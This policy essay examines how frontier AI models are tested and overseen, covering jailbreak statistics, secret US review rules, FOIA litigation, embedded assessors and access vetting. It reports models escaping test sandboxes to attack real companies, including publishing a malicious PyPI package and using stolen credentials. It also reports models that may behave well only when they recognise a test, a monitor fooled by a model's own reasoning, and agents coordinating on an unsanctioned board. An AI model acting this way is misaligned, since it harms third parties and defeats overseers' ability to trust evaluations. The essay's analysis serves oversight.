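A safeguard that fails once in every thousand attempts could plausibly pass this test. If people made a million attempts, about 1,000 would succeed. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts with no successes.

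Even this assumes that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. If the testers tried 100 rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and rewordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts count as something closer to 30 independent ones. The upper bound is then almost 10%.

A bigger problem is that real attackers differ from the testers. The calculation applies only to further attempts of the same kind by similar people. Attackers drop methods that fail and share those that work, and some know things the testers don't. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it, and their success rate doesn't depend on how rarely the testers' own ideas succeeded.

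Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a result reported in hours rather than attempts. If skilled testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, which is a generous assumption, 1,000 hours without one is compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. At that rate, ten equally skilled people would find one in less than a working week, on average. If the testing had lasted 3,000 hours with the same result, the figure would be about one every 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for the same ten people. A popular model gets far more attention than that as soon as it is released, though mostly from less skilled people.

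The testing was still worth doing because it showed that an ordinary user was unlikely to break the safeguards in an afternoon, and many would-be attackers probably give up sooner than that. But a regulator should read "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" as evidence of how much effort an attack takes.

The time it takes to break a safeguard is often more informative than a test in which nobody breaks it. The UK government reported that its AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Readers can compare these times because the testers succeeded in both cases. Two models are much harder to compare when nobody has broken either, because the stronger and weaker safeguards get the same score.

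### Tests that broke into real systems

Testing a powerful model can itself cause harm. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

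In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs, and continued even after noting in its written reasoning that the company was real.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that told a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model registered an account on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.

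The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had ignored or misread strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that in this case the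 testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

A decision about release would have come too late for some of these incidents. The January incident involved a model that was still in development. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model that scanned 9,000 targets was an internal one that Anthropic never meant to release generally. An assessment that begins when a model is ready to sell misses the period before that, where European law may also have a gap.

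Models are also more dangerous during testing than after release, because testers switch off the safeguards to see what the underlying model can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A law that requires more testing by more outside bodies would put more unguarded copies of powerful models on more people's computers, so it should also set rules for containment. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have made the incidents less likely. Neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed the break-ins.

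The incidents are also evidence against the tests meant to predict this kind of behaviour. On the day Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. On 25 June, it corrected the system card's summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the card's main text. A month later it discovered the PyPI attack. The company acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, which will help with the next model that meets this situation but may not help with situations nobody has anticipated.

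### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to see how other models would behave. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't establish what they would do if they were sure their surroundings were real. Anthropic is cautious about how far its results apply outside the laboratory.

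A regulator would worry more about the opposite error, in which a model behaves well because its surroundings look like a test. A clean result is then weak evidence of how the model will behave with customers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and mention it less often. METR saw a good deal of reasoning about the test environment when it tested the same model, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

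METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour and was willing to report it. By the same logic, METR might be more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* argues that a finding of no catastrophic misalignment is becoming indistinguishable from successful lying. That is too strong if it means that no evidence could ever distinguish the two. METR thinks evaluators could make progress with deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't give them.

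Evaluators have also relied on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that this reasoning has become less informative. It can also mislead evaluators. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

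### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

All these problems affect the most recent decision of this kind. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons. As with Mythos 5 in June, the evidence included exercises in which people used the model on a harmless substitute problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card.

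One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare-earth metals. Participants had 16 hours, and 27 of the 32 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

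The evidence on whether the model reaches the threshold is mixed. The estimated time saved is large but, as in June, there was no comparison group. The low feasibility scores are a better reason for Anthropic's verdict, since a plan that wouldn't work poses little danger. But low scores don't always reflect a model's limits. The teams reported significant operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools, so the same model might have done better with better tools.

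Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold, but he objects to Anthropic's method. He argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, and that it should have explained what higher number would have changed its conclusion. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a sudden jump in ability, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

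A calculation with invented numbers shows why he could be right. Suppose that a weapon design works only if the model finds the relevant research, runs the computations, and correctly judges which ideas are sound. If its chances of doing these are 90%, 90% and 10%, the design works about 8% of the time. Now suppose that a new training method raises the 10% to 60%. The average of the three scores rises from 63% to 80%, which looks like an ordinary improvement, but the design now works 49% of the time, six times as often.

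Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 lacks judgment, so testers should measure and report judgment separately. That would take a lot of skilled labour. In an outside review of the same decision for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic depends heavily on exercises that need many human hours, and that it had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May. Testers can run an automated test on every new version of a model, which could reveal a jump in capability within days, but they can't run an exercise with 32 specialists that often.

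Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic's approach produces good decisions most of the time. Defenders of testing can add that when the evidence is public, people can find the mistakes in it. ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's results, and Mowshowitz could ask which number would have triggered CB-2. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could check its analysis. Outsiders cannot examine the judgement behind the June order in any of these ways.

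This reply is convincing as long as testers are honest about uncertainty. An official who reads that a model passed 1,000 hours of testing may be less careful than one who knows there is no good evidence, so a weak test can do more harm than no test. Developers could reduce that danger by publishing, with each result, the failure rate that their testing could not rule out. If Anthropic had written that its testing could not rule out one universal jailbreak per few hundred hours of expert work, officials in June would have had a much better idea of how much protection the safeguards gave.

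## Who checks the evidence, and how much of it can be public

A developer can publish the failure rate that its testing could not rule out, but someone outside the company still needs to check the figure. The US government now does part of this checking for the most powerful models, in secret. It met the 1 August 2026 deadline for finishing the voluntary pre-release testing framework that the June executive order called for, but it has not published the framework.

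### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so classification did not explain the silence. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

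OpenAI, Google and Anthropic know more because they reviewed a draft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would also learn the details.

Everyone else depends on leaks about the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, gathered them for a court in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The framework reportedly applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a 30-day government review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it, and restrict its own employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review.

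If the leaks are accurate, the restriction on employees could interrupt a developer's own safety testing in the month before release. Safety staff may be exempt, but outsiders can't tell.

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. The second defence is weak, because they had already announced that the framework was final, and a government can publish a policy and revise it later. A better defence would be that the public has less need to see the terms of a voluntary scheme, since it binds nobody. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". That fairly describes how a developer would see it after the June order and Kessler's reminder to companies that the government has tools to limit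 their models.

Twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was considering its own rules for frontier AI. They also warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

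The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open-source models, so the harm to their developers may not be small even if the framework does not cover them now. A small laboratory deciding this autumn whether to release its next model openly would want to know what rules might soon apply, and its largest competitors know more about them than it does.

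### The lawsuit and the thirty records

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Treasury, and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science. It asked the court to make them produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the administration has not earned blind trust because it has retaliated against an AI company before. The August ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports the retaliation claim.

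The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, shows page after page of grey redactions. The two sides then narrowed the request to four categories of records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, answered for all four defendants and withheld everything it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

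| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

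The national-security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework later, which US rules allow under strict conditions even after someone has requested it. Either way, companies had already seen a draft, so a court is likely to ask whether the people who read it had security clearances.

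The other grounds also look doubtful for the framework itself. The 2015 law mainly protects information about threats that companies share with the government, but the government wrote the framework. The protection for deliberation generally covers advice given before a decision, not the resulting policy. These grounds are stronger for the messages about partners, because officials say they took the names from confidential customer lists.

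The Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the rest. In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the agencies to state what proportion of each document they could not disclose, and the government in effect replied that it could not disclose any part. Seven pages describing a programme for private companies very likely contain at least one sentence that is safe to publish.

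In the index, the messages approving partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already choosing partners while still writing the rules. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is the draft order. A president's order can direct agencies to use powers they have, but it can't give them powers that Congress withheld.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of this by early November. A judge in such a case may read the withheld records in private and order some or all of them released, so the framework could still become public.

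### What could be published, and what it would cost

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." This distinction is useful, but an assessment also produces results, reasons and some dangerous details, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

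The **criteria** are the levels of ability that concern the government, the safeguards it expects, and the steps and deadlines of a review. Keeping them secret leaves developers unable to prepare and keeps outside experts from noticing what is missing. The usual objections to publishing them, that it would alert attackers and let developers aim just below the thresholds, apply mainly to the test itself.

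For example, Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators do not know whether the government's review tests for the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face break-in in July. If they could see that it does not, they could say so, and officials could add a test before the next model arrives. California's legislators were also voting on AI standards at the end of the summer without having seen the federal framework.

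**Methods.** A reader cannot interpret a score without knowing how the testers prompted the model, how many attempts they allowed and how they treated cheating. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to show different things depending only on how cheating was treated. If testers publish their methods, a developer could train its model on the test, but testers can manage this risk by publishing only some of the questions.

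Suppose a hacking test has 200 questions, and the testers randomly choose half to publish and keep the rest secret. A developer that wants to avoid a restriction trains its model to fail the published questions. The model scores 20% on those and 60% on the secret ones. With 100 questions in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points only once in 20 times, so a gap of 40 points is strong evidence that the developer tuned the model to fail the published questions. A developer that lowered the score by only 10 points could go undetected, and the testers would have to replace the published questions from time to time. Still, publishing half the questions lets outsiders examine their quality without making the test useless.

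**Results.** Publishing safeguard scores could direct criminals to the weakest model. A regulator can reduce this danger by giving the developer time to repair a weakness before publishing it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Capability scores are less sensitive, since developers already publish many of them in system cards. If results stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether two models with the same scores received different treatment. Anthropic complained of such unequal treatment in June, and the public still has only the company's own comparison with which to judge the complaint.

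Explaining why officials restricted a model could expose an intelligence source, but they can usually give their reasons without revealing the source. In August, senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary" (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), and an order to withdraw a model could take the same form. The public part would identify the ability at issue, the test or report that raised the concern, and the conditions for lifting the restriction. Without reasons, a developer cannot fix the fault, and a court has little to review.

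Working jailbreak prompts, exploit code for unrepaired flaws and instructions for making a pathogen should stay out of public reports. But a company or agency can hide embarrassing material by calling it dangerous, so someone independent should read the full text and report on what has been removed. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. It read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the redactions by four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. The government could let an outside body with security clearances review government redactions in the same way.

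Companies can publish a great deal about a dangerous event quickly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, it released a 37-page technical report that explained why its safeguards had failed. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had invited them to investigate, which another developer might not have done. But if a company blamed for a break-in can let outsiders publish that much, the government can presumably publish the rules of a review.

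### Government testers and the research-centre proposal

Publishing evidence helps only if someone has the skill and access to find its flaws. The National Security Agency helped write the standard for covered models and also applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch its mistakes. If the agency's benchmark omits some kind of attack, its verdicts will not account for that attack, and the agency will not notice the omission.

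Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private, non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates are a security centre at MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Appointing them would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because they already work for the department.

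This only partly solves the problem. The centres would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but they depend on the government for their income, and the NSA sponsors the computing centre on Liu's list. A centre could well tell the NSA that a benchmark is flawed, but it would find it harder to tell the public, because the benchmarks are classified and the NSA is a customer. Congress could strengthen the plan by choosing centres with other sponsors and having them also report to congressional committees.

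CAISI already tests models for the Commerce Department with their developers' agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies have since done the same. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites this cooperation to argue that the government needs no coercive power. CAISI's weakness is that it belongs to the department that issued the June order. Officials have also reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations, so readers cannot check Anthropic's account of what CAISI found.

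The government may also lack the expertise to check the evidence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed. According to PYMNTS, he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan served in an administration of the other party and was speaking in June, before the framework existed, but the government has published nothing since then that would prove him wrong.

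The UK's AI Security Institute is outside this dispute, publishes research, and showed with Fable 5 that it can find weaknesses that others miss. But it too relies on developers for access to their models, and the American framework may now limit that access. Conner says it is still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, one of the best independent testers will have less time with each new model and may not be able to explain why.

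### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly worked with finished models, through the same kind of access as customers. They learn little this way about how the company protects the model's weights or what its own AI agents do inside its network. An assessor embedded in the company can examine both.

The change is clearest at Anthropic. METR reports that when it reviewed the company's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a February 2026 report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw far more than the public did, but it mostly had to know what to ask for, and Anthropic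 decided what to hand over.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the six METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Their daily work is similar, but bank examiners have legal powers and a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR's staff have only the rights that Anthropic agreed to.

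OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. "Confidential" could cover almost anything inside a company, and a finding that a model is unsafe to release loses most of its value if it appears a month after the release. The agreements would be stronger if they limited the length of delays and always allowed assessors to disclose that a report had been redacted or delayed.

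Having four assessors with different specialities reduces the risk that all of them miss the same thing. Goodfire, for instance, studies the internal workings of models, while METR is best known for its time-horizon measurements. METR assesses both companies, so it can compare their practices, which no regulator can yet do. However, a blind spot at METR would affect two of the world's leading developers at once.

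METR has been frank about its limits. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which predates these arrangements, it explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It now has more resources, having raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it could probably withstand losing a company's favour. Losing access would be harder to withstand, because only the company can grant it. METR has also disclosed two security incidents this year, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that knows the secrets of two rival developers will attract more capable attackers.

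The most detailed plan for such arrangements comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, appeared in September. They examine seven choices that a company and an assessor have to make: the scope of the work, how to gather information, how long it lasts, when it happens, the terms of engagement, what to disclose, and where to take a serious concern. Their main recommendations are:

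- Developers should begin hosting assessors now.
- The work should cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do and how it secures them, and whether its models are aligned.
- Assessment should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.
- Assessors should have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

Charnock and colleagues add that embedding assessors can provide access under stronger security controls. Embedded assessors do not need a copy of the model on their own computers, which eases the worry that more outside testing means more unsecured copies.

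The recommended subjects fit the summer's break-ins much better than the dispute over Fable 5. That dispute concerned what strangers could do with a released model, so an assessor who spent the spring studying Anthropic's internal agents might have had nothing to say about Amazon's jailbreak. Quarterly reports could also come too late. Fable 5's successor followed it after 84 days, so a model could be released and replaced between two reports. Assessors should therefore also publish at least a short report at each major release. And if the framework restricts employees' access during the government's 30-day review, assessors with an employee's access could lose access to a new model when they most need it.

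All these agreements are voluntary. After the break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. METR and Redwood carried out an excellent investigation at OpenAI's invitation, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite outside investigators.

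### When an assessment protects the company

Independent checking can also make matters worse if it is badly designed. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva warn that such a system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It might also overlook the most important ways harm occurs, or the harms that affect people most.

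A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers could comply without helping applicants whom a biased tool had rejected.

The same could happen with frontier models. Suppose an assessor confirms that a classifier blocks 99% of known jailbreaks. The company can quote this finding, which is true, to customers, legislators and juries, and will benefit from it most when something goes wrong. Few readers will notice that it doesn't cover new jailbreaks, stolen weights or the company's own use of the model.

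The danger is greatest where the company chooses the assessor, sets the scope and decides what to publish. The auditors promised under the White House Accord, who will report to company boards, come closest to this. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is better on publication, but the company still chose METR. One remedy is for a regulator to set the minimum scope and assign assessors from an approved list. Another is to require every assessor to state prominently what it did not examine.

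| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Free of developers, but applies a standard it helped write | Up to 30 days with a model before other partners | Strong in hacking | Keeps its benchmarks and thresholds secret |
| Federally funded research centres (proposed) | Free of developers, dependent on government | Would come through the agencies | Strong in cybersecurity | Doubtful for classified tests |
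| CAISI | Part of the department that issued the June order | By agreement with developers | Experienced, but perhaps short of experts | Reportedly told to stop in June |
| UK AI Security Institute | No part in the American dispute | By agreement with developers | Strong record with jailbreaks | Publishes research |
| METR at Anthropic | Chosen by the company | Like an employee's, for six people | Strong on autonomous AI, less so on biology | Yes, with narrow redactions |
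| OpenAI's four assessors | Chosen by the company | Within an agreed scope | Several specialities | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |

No checker in the table does well in every column. The bodies with government authority publish little, while those that publish most work at a developer's invitation. A law could give outside assessors both a right of entry and a duty to publish. Until such a law exists, a regulator should want any model near a threshold to be examined by at least two checkers with different weaknesses, such as METR and the UK institute.

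### The final decision and the appeal

None of these checkers should also decide whether a model stays on the market, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. In Liu's proposal, the research centres would carry out the assessment, and federal agencies with security clearances would make the final decision. She takes this division from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the cloud computing services it uses, in which an outside assessor examines a service before officials authorise it.

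The FedRAMP precedent supports the division of labour, but failing a frontier review could have more serious consequences. A cloud company that fails FedRAMP can still sell to everyone except the government, while a developer that fails a frontier review could lose its whole market, and its users could lose a tool they rely on. A frontier review therefore needs firmer legal authority and a proper appeal process.

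Requiring government approval for new models would probably take an act of Congress. An analysis in Just Security of the June executive order argues that the administration could not lawfully impose such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Commerce Department has since tested part of this prediction by relying on an export statute, and no court has yet blocked or upheld its action. The senators who wrote in August also want a system set in law, one that is public and technically grounded but still lets the government act quickly when a danger is real.

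Under such a law, the head of a civilian agency could make the decision after reading the assessors' report and hearing from the NSA about who is trying to obtain the model. The appeals process would have to handle cases where the agency may have the facts wrong, as Anthropic claimed in June, and cases where it may have exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech claimed. A judge is well placed to decide whether the agency exceeded its powers but can't tell how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, so a developer who disputes the facts should be able to demand a new test by a different team within days.

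A second team's test helps more when the two teams are less likely to make the same errors. Suppose each team wrongly judges a safe model to be dangerous 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about a safe model 1% of the time. If half of each team's errors come from a flaw in a shared benchmark, both will be wrong about 5% of the time. A team that repeats the NSA's classified test would therefore correct far fewer mistakes than one that designs its own.

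An appeal also creates a risk that dangerous models will return to the market. If each team independently misses 10% of dangerous models, and a model returns whenever either team clears it, 19% of dangerous models will get through instead of 10%. The second result should therefore go back to the official who made the decision instead of automatically cancelling the first. That official should have to explain publicly why one test deserves more weight than the other.

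A court could then review the explanation. A judge can read secret evidence in private, as the judge in Protect Democracy's case may do with the 30 records, and lawyers with security clearances could argue for the developer. The judge would only have to decide whether the agency applied its published criteria and gave a reasonable answer to the second test, not whether the model is dangerous.

Customers who lose access to a model should also be able to appeal, and so should people who think the government has approved one too easily. Secrecy is an even greater obstacle for the second group, because a developer always knows when officials have restricted its model, but the public may never learn that officials reviewed a model, found something worrying and allowed its release. To make these appeals possible, the agency would have to publish its approvals as well as its refusals.

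## Who may use a model that is not open to everyone

An agency that reviews a model can approve it, refuse it, or allow only some people to use it, as the Commerce Department did when it partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June. To allow only some people, the agency needs criteria for choosing users as well as for assessing models. In 2026 American officials and developers chose users in four ways: by nationality, by whether they ran critical infrastructure in the United States, by vetting their professional background, and by agreeing on a list with the government.

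### Citizenship in the June order

The best argument for choosing users by citizenship is that a foreign state can order its citizens and companies to hand over what they know, and American police and courts may be unable to reach them afterwards. Citizenship also appears on an official document, so nobody has to judge a user's motives in a hurry. Finally, export law, which officials had ready to use on 12 June, distinguishes foreigners from Americans.

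Citizenship is only loosely related to whether someone will misuse a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a million users, half of them foreign, and that 100 users want to use it for attacks, 80 of them foreign. A ban on foreign users would stop at most 80 attackers, leave the 20 American attackers with access, and shut out 499,920 harmless people, more than 6,000 for each attacker stopped. If half of the foreign attackers evaded the ban by posing as Americans, that ratio would double.

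Checking citizenship is also difficult. A check at login would not have been enough, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers. Many companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee or contractor can send a prompt to Fable 5 without opening an Anthropic account. US export rules also generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a company would need to know its users' immigration status as well as their citizenship.

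The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company had hired and could supervise. Employees may be able to get closer to the model's weights than any customer can, which is a reason to include them. But an American employee could do as much harm. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign staff for Mythos 5.

### Critical infrastructure in the United States

Lutnick's letter of 26 June also exempted the "foreign national employees" of the organisations on his list (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Whether a Canadian engineer at a bank could use Mythos 5 therefore depended on whether the bank was on the list. Officials no longer treated foreign citizenship as disqualifying and relied on American employers to know their own staff.

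*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the model was going to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". This criterion is based on how much damage an attack on the organisation would do, rather than how likely its staff are to misuse the model. It is fairly easy to check, since banks and power companies already hold licences. But an organisation that runs critical infrastructure is not necessarily a safe one. Telephone networks are critical infrastructure, yet Semafor also reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company.

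The criterion can also favour large organisations. Before June, Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. An attack on a rural hospital would affect far fewer people, yet Trump's June executive order, printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

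### Professional vetting by the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for security professionals whose work the ordinary safeguards would block. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was planning a more standardised way to admit vetted users to Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In October it opened its newer Mythos models to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

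| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

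Individuals must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for the second tier if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers, and supplies recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry. It relies more on the applicant's word for security, where organisations only attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use.

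The limits on user numbers make sense because any account can be stolen. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, an organisation with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one theft, and one with 75 users about a 7% chance. Across 100 organisations with 75 users each, at least one account would almost certainly be stolen each year. Vetting therefore has to continue after approval. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

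OpenAI's programme is based on similar ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists objective criteria and strong identity checks, meant to give legitimate defenders of any size access. SecurityBrief reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A qualified tester with a clean record can still sell what the model finds, and OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for businesses, that these checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

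Vetting also wrongly excludes people. A brilliant self-taught researcher who works alone can get only Anthropic's lowest tier of access, while a mediocre firm with the right certificates can get the second.

Developers prefer to decide access by a user's identity and use of the model rather than by citizenship. The same request can be an attack or a defence, depending on who owns the system and whether they agreed to the test, and a user's citizenship doesn't show either. Developers can also see what approved users do, so the first check need not be perfect. They would also lose most of the world's customers under a citizenship rule.

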